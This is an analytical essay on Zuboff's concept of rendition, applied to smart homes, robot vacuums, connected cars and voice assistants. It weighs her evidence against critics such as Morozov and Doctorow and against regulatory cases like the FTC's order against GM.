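# Shoshana Zuboff's concept of rendition: smart homes, voice assistants, wearables and the body

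## What does Zuboff mean by rendition?

Rendition is Shoshana Zuboff's word for the practices that turn human experience into behavioral data. Examples include a thermostat logging when a family goes to bed and a phone recording a walk to work. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019), an American social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, describes an economic order in which companies take human experience as free raw material and profit from using it to predict and shape behavior. Chapters 7 to 9 describe how data collection spread from the web to homes, cars, speech and bodies.

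### From experience to forecast

The chain starts with something a person does, such as the Google search that Zuboff discusses in Chapter 3. Besides its keywords, a search leaves behind data on phrasing, spelling, click patterns, time spent on a page, and location. In its first years Google stored these by-products haphazardly. Then its engineers saw that they could use them to improve search results and build features such as spell check and translation. Zuboff does not object to this arrangement. People needed search, Google needed their data to improve it, and the improvements benefited the people who had supplied the data.

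After the dot-com crash, Google's investors wanted revenue, and the company began to use the same logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff uses the term "behavioral surplus" for data beyond what a company needs to provide or improve its service. Google's software turns this surplus into "prediction products," which forecast what people will do now, soon or later, and Google sells them to other businesses. The company's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

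Calling the forecast the product is an interpretation, because advertisers on Google buy clicks or placements, and Google uses the forecast in the auction that decides whose advertisement appears. The interpretation is reasonable, since better forecasts make each placement worth more. It also explains how Google's executives can keep repeating that the company does not sell personal data. In Zuboff's account, users are the source of the raw material rather than the product, which is what the saying about free services calls them.

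### Two senses of "render"

In chapter 8, Zuboff calls the step from experience to data "rendition" and defines it as "the concrete operational practices through which dispossession is accomplished". *The Reality Business* (2020), a blog post assembled from her coinages, reproduces the passage. To render can mean to turn one thing into another, as a cook renders oil from fat or a translator renders Latin into English. It can also mean to hand something over, a sense Zuboff links to "surrender". *Rendition* (2025), a blogger's summary of the chapter, connects the first sense to the technical conversion of experience into data, and the second to what people do, often unknowingly, when they use a digital system.

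Zuboff uses the word "rendition" to slow the reader down. A family's bedtime becomes data only when somebody builds a device to log it, but "data collection" suggests that the data was already there to be picked up. The industry's phrases "digital exhaust" and "digital breadcrumbs" suggest that it was litter.

Zuboff therefore objects to proposals to pay people for their data or make them its owners. In chapter 3 she calls it "obscene" to reduce the harm to users' lack of payment, because a price would legitimize the extraction. She asks instead who decided that this part of life should become data, and whether the person concerned knew there was a decision to make. She argues that companies have taken over people's decision rights, meaning the power to choose what to disclose and what to keep secret, and that Google keeps many secrets of its own. She classes data ownership, like encryption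 and opting out, as a "counter-declaration", a defense that may protect one person but lets the practice continue.

A defender of ownership could reply that owners may refuse to sell, so a property right also covers the earlier decision. That is true where people know what a device records and can refuse the recording without losing much. The dispute is therefore partly about how much people lose by refusing, which is a factual question.

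### The reality business

In chapter 7, Zuboff argues that competition leads a company built on search queries to take an interest in people's bedtimes. Forecasts improve with more data, so companies first compete to gain more users, record more clicks and keep longer logs. Once several companies have enormous, similar logs, another billion clicks gives none of them an edge, but their customers will still pay more for forecasts that are closer to certain. Zuboff calls this pressure to improve forecasts the prediction imperative.

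More variety in the data helps at that point, and Zuboff calls the gain from it economies of scope. Companies can collect data from physical life, such as at the breakfast table, in the car and on a run in the park. They can also collect more intimate data about personality, mood and emotion, on the theory that a person's state of mind predicts a purchase better than past purchases do.

Even varied data supports only a guess about what people will do, and the surest way to make the guess come true is to influence their behavior. Suppose one in fifty players of a phone game would have walked into a certain café this afternoon. If the game puts a prize inside, many more will go, and whoever sells visits to the café has less need of an accurate forecast. Pokémon Go, a game that began inside Google, did steer its players toward bars, restaurants and shops that paid for the traffic. Zuboff calls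 the gain in certainty "economies of action". Drawing on her interviews with engineers, she distinguishes tuning (giving a small cue at the right moment), herding (arranging a person's surroundings to remove other choices) and conditioning (rewarding a behavior until it becomes a habit). When companies extend both data collection and this kind of influence into physical life, she calls it the "reality business".

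Engineers wanted computers in everything long before anyone sold forecasts this way. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1991 that the most profound technologies disappear because people stop noticing them. His model was writing, which a literate person can read on a street sign without effort. He also warned that rooms full of networked sensors could serve a tyranny. At Davos in January 2015, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, predicted that the internet would disappear because people would have so many connected devices around and on them that they would no longer sense it. Zuboff opens chapter 7 with Schmidt's remark and sees Weiser's idea in it. By 2015, however, Google made its money from behavioral data, so people who stopped noticing the devices would also stop noticing that they were being recorded.

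In a New Left Review essay on Zuboff, Rob Lucas highlights a precedent from her book. In the 1960s the scientist R. Stuart Mackay developed telemetry to track wild animals, then turned to the idea of steering them from a distance. Zuboff describes the companies as making the same move, from watching people to steering them.

### The Aware Home

Zuboff's main example is meant to show that a house can be full of sensors while its occupants control the data. In 2000, computer scientists and engineers at Georgia Tech worked on the Aware Home, a house whose sensors would exchange information with small computers worn by the occupants. The house was to monitor people's whereabouts and activities constantly, and even their medical conditions. This involved a great deal of rendition, but the team assumed that the resulting knowledge would belong to the people who lived there. In Zuboff's account,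 the information ran in a closed loop between the house and its occupants, who kept it on their own wearable computers and decided what the house recorded, for what purpose, and who saw it.

She sets beside it the Nest thermostat, made by a company that Google's parent, Alphabet, owned and then merged into Google in 2018. The thermostat also senses motion and learns a household's habits, but it uploads its data to Google's servers. By Zuboff's reading of the terms that come with it, household information goes on to other devices, to unnamed personnel and to outside firms, for predictive analysis and for sale to further parties. (Terms of this kind establish what a company reserves the right to do. How often it does so is another matter.)

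Rendition can therefore exist without surveillance capitalism, though surveillance capitalism needs rendition to supply the data for its forecasts. According to Zuboff, a firm that collects behavioral data with permission and solely to improve its product is practicing capitalism but not surveillance capitalism. In 2019 she thought that Apple mostly met this standard and that Amazon was crossing into surveillance capitalism.

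Zuboff's use of "rendition" is not entirely consistent. In chapter 8 she ties it to dispossession, which would exclude the Aware Home, since nobody dispossesses its occupants. In chapter 1 she allows that a person may choose to render her own experience. The wider sense, which includes voluntary rendition, is better because the comparison of the two houses makes no sense without it.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the Aware Home was a research design that never had to earn money, while the thermostat is a commercial product. The comparison shows that engineers could plan a house that sensed nearly everything and stored the record inside it, but not whether any company could have sold such a house at a price people would pay and kept its software up to date for twenty years.

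### What her evidence can support

Zuboff based her account of what companies are after on patents, earnings calls, speeches, conferences, videos and company policies. Between 2012 and 2015 she also interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, who had a combined 586 years of experience in the industry. She started with a few respected data scientists, senior developers and specialists in the "internet of things" (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), who then introduced her to colleagues. She promised all of them anonymity. She had begun an earlier round of interviews in 2006, with entrepreneurs and staff in the United States and Britain, but lost the material when lightning struck her house and burned it down.

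These sources are good evidence of what companies aim to do, but much weaker evidence of results. A patent shows that a company thought a method worth protecting, and an engineer can describe what the team was trying to build, but the patent holder may never build the thing. Executives on earnings calls have a strong incentive to overstate what the technology can do, engineers who recommend one another may share an outlook, and outsiders cannot check anonymous interviews. It would take sales figures, experiments or audits to show whether a sensor in the bedroom improves a forecast, by how much, and whether anyone then behaved differently.

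Some material in the book comes closer to evidence of results. Microsoft researchers on the Bing search engine wrote in 2017 that a 0.1 percent gain in the accuracy of click predictions would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. If that is even roughly right, the incentive to predict better is very strong. But the estimate concerns search advertising, where Microsoft already had the data, and Zuboff is inferring that the same incentive extends to the home.

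### Does she assume the logic she sets out to prove?

Her critics have challenged that inference. Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism’s New Clothes*, a review for *The Baffler*, grants that the book documents these companies' operations exhaustively but complains that it focuses on surveillance at the expense of capitalism. cristobalrn (2021), in *Capitalism’s new clothes*, a Spanish-language summary of the review, explains that Morozov separates a modest claim from an ambitious one. The modest claim is that Google and Facebook fight over data and that consumers' autonomy suffers as a result. Morozov finds this thin for a book of some 700 pages. The ambitious claim is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with imperatives that override the ordinary ones. Zuboff opens the book by defining it as "a new economic order". Morozov finds no proof of this claim, only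 the circular argument that surveillance capitalists extract data because the imperatives of surveillance capitalism require them to.

Morozov's simpler explanation is that companies want long-term profits, and they gather data and shape behavior where that helps them beat their rivals. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding it, and he thinks the hope of outlasting competitors explains this better than a desire for data. Amazon uses what it learns from Kindle readers both to recommend books and to advertise, so it falls on both sides of the line Zuboff draws. Morozov's theory would also still hold if a company moved from targeted advertising to cloud computing or artificial intelligence because these were more profitable.

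Zuboff has a partial defense, because she writes that competition and profit-seeking continue under the new order. On that reading, the prediction imperative is a hypothesis about businesses that depend on forecasting behavior, and it has to be checked product by product. The objection weakens the concept of rendition less than the theory around it, because anyone can establish that a device turns bedtimes into data without first settling what drives the whole economy.

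Lucas objects instead to the word "surplus". He points out that data does not get used up, so there is no point where the data needed to improve the service ends and the surplus begins. The same click can both improve a search engine and target an advertisement. Behavioral surplus is therefore confused as a quantity and works better as the name of a use. But Lucas notes that this reading creates another problem, because Zuboff also finds surplus in China's social credit system, whose purpose is social control rather than sales.

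Lucas also doubts the imperative. Google and Facebook get nearly all their revenue from advertising, which is a cost to the companies that buy it. If a household has $50 to spend on dinner this week, a perfect forecast that it will spend the money at one restaurant is no use to the restaurant next door. Lucas argues that beyond a certain accuracy, money spent on better prediction is wasted. This seems right for the market as a whole. But a single company can still gain by forecasting a little better than its rival, as the Bing estimate implies, so companies may keep competing to improve their predictions even if they gain nothing collectively. The argument does undercut the idea that this competition must end in total knowledge of everybody.

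Lucas adds that the state barely appears in Zuboff's account except as a source of bad laws and better ones. In the 1970s, decades before Google existed, the aerospace and electronics company TRW, which had close ties to the CIA, gathered data on the conduct of tens of millions of American consumers to sell to potential creditors.

### Whose experience?

Zuboff writes about what companies know about "us", and Kafer, in *Surveillance capitalism and its racial discontents*, asks who that includes. Kafer argues that Zuboff's focus on consumers leads her to overlook surveillance in production, labor and management, and that writing as if rendition affected everyone alike hides how unequal its effects are. Zuboff lists blood, eyes, faces and gait among the "new territories" of rendition. Yet American law used blood to determine the status of Black and Indigenous people, and eugenicists and criminologists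 were classifying faces and fingerprints long before wearable sensors existed. Kafer most sharply criticizes Zuboff's line that "we are the native peoples now", which compares people with smartphones to people whom Spanish invaders robbed and killed.

A dispute in West Virginia supports the point about workers. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* reports that teachers there who failed to earn 3,000 points on Go365, a workplace health app, by the end of the year would pay $25 a month and face higher deductibles. The program became voluntary before the teachers went on strike in 2018, but anger about it had helped cause the strike, and the program has since ended. Unlike people who choose to buy a gadget, the teachers faced a penalty for refusing that came with their jobs. They fought the app together, as employees, and this kind of resistance is hard to see through a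 theory built around the individual consumer. The app illustrates the mechanism of rendition well, but the dispute counts against the claim that rendition is new and against the use of "us".

The best reply to the critics starts from Zuboff's later papers, where her emphasis changes. In *Caveat Usor*, she treats surveillance capitalism as "epistemic inequality", an inequality in what people and companies are able to know. This helps answer Lucas, because such inequality requires neither theft nor a measurable surplus. Copying a record takes nothing away from the person it describes, but the company still knows more. The concept also leaves room for Kafer's criticism, since the inequality can be greater for some groups than for others, though Zuboff would have to drop the universal "us".

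The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, presents later social harms as effects of the founding economic operations, and begins from a political failure: "Surveillance capitalism is what happened when US democracy stood down." If one mechanism explains many harms that otherwise look unrelated, that is some reason to believe in it, but ordinary profit-seeking under weak regulation would explain many of the same harms. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when data from homes, voices and bodies is unprofitable. Morozov would then expect companies to lose interest in the data, while Zuboff would expect them to keep collecting it.

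## Can owners of smart homes and connected cars refuse?

Most smart products come with a privacy policy and a way to turn off data collection, so in theory their owners can refuse. In chapter 8, Zuboff argues that this consent is hollow, because manufacturers make the product worse for anyone who withholds it. She sums up their offer as "Bend the knee or we degrade your purchase."

One of Zuboff's examples is the Sleep Number bed, whose sensors measure heart rate, breathing and movement to produce a nightly score. On page eight of its twelve-page privacy policy, the manufacturer says that submitting information is entirely up to customers, but that some features may be unavailable without it. Whether that is coercion depends on the feature. A night's sleep can't be scored without measuring it, so customers who switch off the sensors have no grounds to complain about losing the score. They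 would have good grounds if the mattress could no longer be raised or lowered. Zuboff's charge of coercion holds where a company withdraws a feature that would have worked without the data, and she rarely checks whether it would have.

### The Roomba's floor plans

Zuboff's main household example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from the American company iRobot. By 2017 the top models had a camera, extra sensors and software that let the machine map a home while tracking its own position. That July the chief executive, Colin Angle, discussed the maps with Reuters. According to Zuboff, the plan was to sell customers' floor plans as a new source of revenue, possibly through a deal with Google, Amazon or Apple within two years.

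Reuters corrected that account long before her book came out. About four days after publishing the story, it added a note replacing "sell maps" with "share maps for free with customer consent", which Pixel Envy's blog post *The Roomba Privacy Angle* reproduces. The original wording was the reporter's paraphrase. Angle himself spoke of a map "that the user has allowed to be shared", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Your Roomba is also gathering data about the layout of your home*. Within days he and a spokesperson promised that "iRobot will never sell your data", according to MacRumors' *iRobot CEO clarifies comment* (2017).

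The available evidence favors the corrected version, though Angle may have said more to Reuters than the quotation shows, then retreated when customers got angry. Without the sale, Zuboff's example loses its main link to her theory. Her other evidence of a payoff is iRobot's share price, which rose from $35 to $102 in the year to June 2017. The interview took place the following month, so investors could not have been reacting to what Angle said in it.

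Giving the maps away could still have helped iRobot. In IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CEO Colin Angle on privacy and robots in the home*, an interview from that September, Angle said that for a house to work smarter, it "needs to understand itself". Customers whose lights and thermostat rely on the vacuum's map have a reason not to switch to a rival brand. Keeping those customers is an ordinary commercial motive that doesn't involve selling predictions.

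Zuboff's list of what owners lose by refusing also needs correcting. She writes that customers who will not share mapping data can no longer start or pause the vacuum by phone, schedule a cleaning, see reports of where it has been, receive automatic updates or send it to one dirty patch. But she also reports that Angle told the website Mashable that if customers do not opt in to the mapping service, the robot still makes a map but sends only usage data to iRobot's servers, for display on the phone. If so, declining the mapping service should leave the app working, and owners lose the functions on her list only if they stop all data sharing by cutting the wireless connection. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a phone cannot start a vacuum it has no connection to, but a timer inside the vacuum could run a schedule without sending any data.

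A later case involving the Roomba shows the limits of consent, because testers who had agreed to share recordings had no control over the pictures once other firms had them. In December 2022 the journalist Eileen Guo reported that photographs taken inside homes by test versions of the robot, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up in private social media groups. iRobot had sent the images out for labeling, to train software that recognizes objects in a robot's path, and some of the labelers had posted them. The company replied that these were development machines, which it never sold, and that the testers had signed agreements to share the recordings.

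Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in August 2022. Mind Matters' *Never Mind Alexa; Is Even Roomba Spying on Us?* quotes Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called the deal "a natural extension of the surveillance reach that Amazon already has". The companies dropped it in January 2024, after the European Commission objected that Amazon could use its online store to disadvantage rival vacuums. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan that handed it to Picea, a Chinese company that made its robots and was its main lender. Whoever controls the company controls the stored maps, and owners who had trusted iRobot with a map had no say over either buyer.

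### A thousand contracts

Zuboff has better evidence that people do not know what they agree to. Guido Noto La Diega and Ian Walden, legal scholars at the University of London, analyzed the terms of the Nest thermostat and estimated that buying one could mean reviewing nearly a thousand contracts. That figure applies to someone who uses the whole Nest ecosystem, including other firms' devices and apps, which each have their own terms. A buyer who only wants to set the temperature faces far fewer contracts, though still more than most people would read.

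According to Zuboff, buyers who refuse Nest's own terms give up the updates that keep the thermostat reliable and secure. She says the results could include frozen pipes, failed smoke alarms and hacked home systems. She cites no household where this happened, but the example supports her charge better than the Roomba does, because a company can fix a security flaw without tracking when a family goes to bed.

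Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how people handle such documents by asking 543 participants to join a fictitious social network. Zuboff reports that 74 percent chose a "quick join" option that bypassed both the terms of service and the privacy policy. In the published paper, the option bypassed only the privacy policy, and everyone then saw the terms. Zuboff also writes that the documents needed at least 45 minutes to read, which matches the paper's estimates of 29 to 32 minutes for the privacy policy and 15 to 17 for the terms. She reports that people who looked at the documents spent a median of 14 seconds on them, while the paper highlights averages of 73 seconds for the policy and 51 for the terms. These figures are compatible, since a few careful readers can raise an average well above the median, and all are far below the estimated reading times. The terms included a clause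 that gave the network the user's first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of participants missed the planted clauses.

Car buyers see the terms at the dealership, at the end of a long purchase, so they may not read them carefully, even if people tend to read more carefully before buying a thermostat or a car than before joining a free website.

### Insurance, repossession and the "uncontract"

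Refusal can cost drivers money. In chapter 7, Zuboff discusses telematics, the sensors and data links that report on a vehicle from a distance. They let insurers base premiums on how a person drives instead of on indirect clues such as age. The consultancy Deloitte advised insurers to record when and where customers drive, how hard they brake, how fast they turn and whether they signal. It acknowledged that most consumers reject such monitoring. It recommended offering savings large enough to overcome customers' reluctance, presenting the monitoring as a game, and emphasizing that surveillance is "part of the world we live in now, for better or worse".

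There is a case for basing car insurance prices on monitored driving. An industry expert in Zuboff's book points out that 16-year-olds have many accidents, but not all of them drive badly, and the careful ones currently pay for the rest. But careful drivers gain most from monitoring, so they are likely to accept it first. The drivers who remain unmonitored then look riskier as a group, and their premiums go up, even for those who only objected to being watched.

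Zuboff cites Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who wrote that if a borrower stops making car payments, it is now easier to instruct the monitoring system not to let the car start and to signal where to collect it. Spireon, a telematics company, offered lenders a system that alerted drivers who had fallen behind on payments, disabled the car after a set period and located it for the repossession agent. Varian described these arrangements as a new form of contract. Zuboff calls them the "uncontract", because a program imposes the penalty without the discussion, judgment and trust that people use to deal with a broken promise. She asks what happens if a child is in the car or there is a blizzard.

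A lender could reply that the borrower accepted these conditions and that repossession is much older than telematics. Lenders who can recover a car cheaply may also lend to people they would otherwise turn away, which is part of what Varian means when he writes that monitoring makes new transactions feasible. But a program can't make exceptions that nobody planned for, as a repossession agent can by deciding to come back tomorrow after finding a child in the back seat. The term "uncontract" describes this loss of discretion well, but it is misleading for the whole arrangement because that still starts with a signed loan.

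### General Motors and OnStar

Zuboff quotes the chief executive of the insurer Allstate asking whether his company should sell the information it gets from people driving around. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting and selling such driving data from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent. GM offers emergency help, navigation and voice assistance through OnStar. Over time it gathered more data through the service, including some drivers' precise location every three seconds. A feature called Smart Driver recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. According to the FTC's complaint, a GM executive at a 2015 investor conference on making money from OnStar enthused that 4G made a big difference to how much data the company could get out of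 the car.

The buyers included two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* reports that they received names, addresses, vehicle identification numbers, mileage, and records of hard braking, acceleration and driving above 80 miles per hour. LexisNexis also got time stamps and seat belt use. The brokers used the vehicle identification numbers to match each event to a person and sold reports to insurers, which used them to set rates and deny coverage.

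GM often told drivers that Smart Driver would help them assess their own driving, and some drivers did not know they were enrolled. One customer complained to the company, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle similar claims by 36 state attorneys general. The states put the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. That is about $21 per driver, but the money goes to the states. Minnesota's share is $7.1 million, according to its Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors* (2026).

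Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, reports the states' claims that dealership staff earned bonuses for signing customers up and that GM ranked dealerships by their enrollment numbers. They also say GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them, later unenrolled them without admitting the mistake, and left the data it had already sold with the brokers and insurers. GM responds that it ended Smart Driver in 2024 and has strengthened its privacy practices. Texas, which is still suing, alleges that enrollment looked like a compulsory step in taking ownership of the car. Drivers in a separate lawsuit allege that GM threatened to take away OnStar services if they did not opt in to Smart Driver.

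If these allegations are true, consent meant as little as Zuboff thinks, though mostly for a different reason. Drivers cannot refuse a sale they have not heard of. Only the alleged threat to withdraw services matches her claim that companies punish refusal.

The FTC finalized its settlement with GM in January 2026. The *Decision and Order*, which GM accepted without admitting or denying the allegations, bars the company from disclosing location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. GM must also get express consent before collecting such data, with exceptions for purposes such as emergency response and safety research. It must request this consent outside the privacy policy and separately for each unrelated service. The consent rules last for the order's full 20 years, according to the FTC's announcement.

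One provision addresses the practice Zuboff describes in chapter 8. GM may not degrade a product or service to penalize a driver for withholding consent, unless the data is technically necessary for it to work. The same rule would protect a customer who only wants the mattress to work, but one who wants a sleep score would still lose it by refusing. The provision's weakness is that GM decides how its products work. If its engineers route a feature through the company's servers, the data becomes necessary, even if another design could have kept it in the car, as the Aware Home kept its data in the house.

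### Prediction or monopoly?

Cory Doctorow, a writer and longtime activist with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, has a different explanation of why owners struggle to refuse. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, his 2020 reply to Zuboff, he argues that she believes too much of the industry's boasting about how well it can predict and influence people. He attributes the companies' power to monopoly and to laws that let them control products after selling them. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the digital locks on software and distributing tools that do it. A competitor might be able to write a program that runs a thermostat without sending data anywhere, but selling it can be a crime if installing it means breaking a lock. The owner then has to accept the manufacturer's terms or a less useful thermostat.

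Doctorow calls the way platforms decline "enshittification". *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) reports a talk at Harvard in which he described how companies attract users with promises, for instance about privacy, then betray them to business customers, and finally betray the business customers too. The states' case against GM fits the first two steps well, since they allege that GM promised not to give insurers data without consent and then sold the data to brokers who supplied them.

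Doctorow also argues that technology companies keep promising to conquer new industries because their share prices depend on growth. One of Zuboff's own interviewees, the marketing director of a firm that sells software for linking smart devices, told her that the internet of things was "all push, not pull", and that Silicon Valley had decided it must be the next big thing so that companies there could grow. This pursuit of growth explains the spread of sensors even if companies have no need for better forecasts.

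The Roomba fits neither theory neatly. No evidence suggests that iRobot sold forecasts based on its maps, which counts against Zuboff. But iRobot had many rivals, which undercut its prices before it went bankrupt. Many of their vacuums also map the home and connect to a company's app, so competition alone did not make it normal to keep the map on the machine. Still, competition law kept iRobot's maps from Amazon when customers' consent would have given them no veto, which supports Doctorow.

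Zuboff's theory best explains GM's motive. A car manufacturer far from Silicon Valley sold behavioral data that insurers used to judge risk, much as chapter 7 would lead one to expect. Doctorow better explains why drivers could do so little about it. GM has many competitors when people choose a car, but after the sale it still controls the built-in modem and software. GM closed Smart Driver after a public outcry, which fits Morozov's simpler view that companies gather data as long as it is profitable. A lack of money and of other lenders probably explains the case of the borrower with the disabled car better than either prediction or monopoly.

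### Should the practice be illegal?

Doctorow's diagnosis points toward breaking up monopolies and legalizing the tools that unlock products, but Zuboff wants to prohibit the practice itself. In chapter 8 she compares voluntary guidelines for health apps to asking early factory owners to stop using child labor. Laws had to end that, she argues, because the abuse was part of how the owners made money. She returned to the comparison in El País in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026). The newspaper's summary calls for abolishing business practices with an unacceptable human cost and gives child labor and slavery as precedents. In a December 2025 interview with the newspaper, she described AI as surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand, so she would presumably want a ban to cover some of the data companies collect to train it.

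Better consent forms would not satisfy Zuboff, because each person would still have to bargain alone over something she thinks no company should ask for. Car insurance is a good argument for her view, because if one driver's agreement to be monitored raises what another pays for refusing, consent is no longer a private matter between a customer and a company.

A ban could remove features people want. A robot vacuum uses its map to avoid covering the same floor twice. OnStar cannot direct an ambulance to a car without the car's location, and a careful 16-year-old may welcome an insurer that monitors their driving. A ban could still be justified, since legislatures banned child labor even though families who relied on their children's wages lost income. But supporters have to show a harm serious enough to justify the loss, and the harm of storing a floor plan on a vacuum cleaner is hard to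 compare with the harm of a child working in a mill.

A legal ban on recording would end services such as maps and emergency response, while a ban on selling the data or using it to set prices could preserve them. The GM order includes a small ban of the narrower kind. For five years, GM may not give driving data to consumer reporting agencies even if the driver agrees. After that, it may do so if the driver consents. During the ban, GM may still send a car's location to emergency responders without asking the driver, and drivers who want a discount for good driving can sign up for an insurer's own tracking device.

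## What do voice assistants take from conversation?

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant carry out spoken requests. In chapter 9, Zuboff argues that they turn talk into two kinds of data. Companies learn what people want from what they say, and use their vocabulary, pronunciation, intonation, cadence, inflection and dialect to train the speech recognition needed to act on any request. She describes companies seeking recordings worldwide. Microsoft built mock apartments in several cities to record volunteers talking as they would at home, and the Chinese search company Baidu collected speech in every dialect.

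What people ask for fits Zuboff's theory better than recordings of how they speak. A request for dog food helps a company predict what a household will buy. A recording of a Glaswegian making that request mainly helps the assistant recognize Glaswegian accents, so it becomes behavioral surplus only when a company uses it for something else, such as guessing the speaker's mood.

### One request, step by step

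Suppose someone asks Alexa to add dog food to the shopping list. The microphone on the Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, is always on, and a program on the device checks the sound for the wake word, "Alexa". After detecting it, the Echo sends audio to Amazon's servers, where software turns it into text, identifies the request and adds the item to the list. Outside companies also offer apps for the Echo, called skills. When a request involves a skill, Amazon passes on keywords from the transcript but keeps the audio, according to *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested 450 skills and found that 446 contacted Amazon, while only 31 contacted third parties such as advertising and audio services.

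Amazon may then have a recording, a transcript and a record of what the request led to. Human reviewers also listen to some recordings to check the software's transcripts. Zuboff quotes a journalist who took such a job and heard people give their full names and schedule doctor's appointments, although the companies described the recordings as anonymous. In April 2019, after her book came out, Bloomberg reported that thousands of people did this work for Amazon. The company later let customers opt out of this review.

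A 2023 case supports Zuboff's point about the value of how people speak. The FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings for years and failing to honor parents' requests to delete them. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were useful for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon paid $25 million to settle the case.

The Echo can also mistake other speech for its wake word. In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played television shows near several smart speakers, which activated by mistake between 1.5 and 19 times a day on average, depending on the model. The researchers found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly.

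Zuboff tends to blur the difference between constant recording and recording that is accidental or requested. She writes that Samsung's smart televisions recorded everything people said near them and sent it away for transcription, but the Samsung policy she quotes covers only speech captured "through your use of Voice Recognition". Her best-documented television case doesn't involve speech. Vizio identified what people watched from the pixels on 11 million screens and sold their viewing histories, which led to a $2.2 million settlement in 2017. She also cites an Amazon patent for a "voice-sniffer algorithm" that would respond to words such as "love" and "bought" with offers, but Iqbal and colleagues write that Amazon does not directly use voice recordings to target advertisements.

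### Do spoken commands affect advertising?

To find out what Amazon does with commands, Iqbal and colleagues set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address. On each of nine speakers, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in a different category, such as pets, dating or connected cars, and had a computer voice speak the sample commands. The tenth speaker, the control, had no skills and received no commands. The team then logged a browser in to each account and repeatedly visited the same 200 websites. On these sites, advertisers' bids for each ad space pass through the visitor's browser, so the researchers could read them. If advertisers bid more to reach the pets account than the control, they probably know something about the pets account.

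Installing the skills made no clear difference. After the commands, the median bid for each of the nine accounts was between 1.9 and 5.2 times the control's. The increase was statistically significant for six of them after correction for the nine comparisons. The paper's most striking figure, bids up to 30 times higher, is weaker evidence because it compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average bid, and any set of bids is likely to include some far above the average. The overall increase for that account was not significant.

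Each category had only one account, so a quirk of the account could look like an effect of the commands. Only a few of the 334 advertisements that the team inspected by hand matched an account's interests, such as a dehumidifier advertised seven times to the health account, which had an air quality skill. But Amazon's own records listed advertising interests for three of the nine accounts. Some made sense, such as fashion for the fashion account, and some did not, such as pet supplies for the smart home account. Stronger evidence than the bids came after the team released its findings, when Amazon updated its Alexa help pages to say that it uses people's interactions with the speaker to target advertising.

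Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues compared Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri in *Echoes of Privacy* (2024), running 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. To find the labels that the companies attach to their users, such as "renter" or "interested in fashion", they checked Google's advertising settings and requested the personal data that Amazon and Apple held. The results therefore cover users' profiles but not which advertisements people saw.

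General questions to Alexa about fashion, books or pets produced no labels, but commands, such as adding a product to a shopping list, produced the expected label every time, after an average of 8.4 days in the case of pet supplies. Where the researchers could enter the same commands on Amazon's website, these also worked every time, and about as quickly. Someone who adds dog food to a shopping list through Alexa gives Amazon information about their interests, but would give it as much by clicking.

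Google's labels were often wrong. Of 200 new, unused accounts, 195 were already labeled as belonging to homeowners without children. After scripted spoken questions, 80 percent of the accounts posing as renters and 70 percent of those posing as married people had the right label, but none of those posing as parents did. Typed searches produced more accurate labels, averaging 63 percent accuracy across seven labels. The paper's average for voice is 48 percent, but this leaves out two labels that spoken questions never produced. Including them lowers the average to 34 percent.

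The team found no labels for Siri, even though Apple's policies allow the company to infer users' interests. This is good evidence, but not proof, that Apple made no such inferences, because the finding depends on what Apple disclosed.

In both studies, the researchers addressed every command to the assistant, so neither tested the popular suspicion that phones and speakers eavesdrop on private conversations to choose advertisements. In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings. Some users in the lawsuit said they had seen advertisements for things they had only talked about. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. Zuboff writes that smart speakers render "rivers of casual talk", but in the Alexa tests the useful data came from shopping commands.

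### The race to become the One Voice

Zuboff predicted that companies would race to own the "One Voice", the single assistant through which people deal with every market, from restaurants and banks to plumbers and airlines. Its owner would collect so much speech that rivals might never catch up, and could also sell more, because shoppers who only have to speak are less likely to hesitate, compare or worry about their bank balance. She cites an Amazon executive who said that when the company sells a device, people generally buy more blue jeans, little black dresses and shoes.

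Zuboff's main example is Alexa. Amazon opened it to outside developers, made deals with Ford and BMW, agreed to put Echos in the nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort, and worked with home builders who installed its speakers in ceilings. These moves show that Amazon wanted Alexa everywhere, but they did not bring in the expected revenue.

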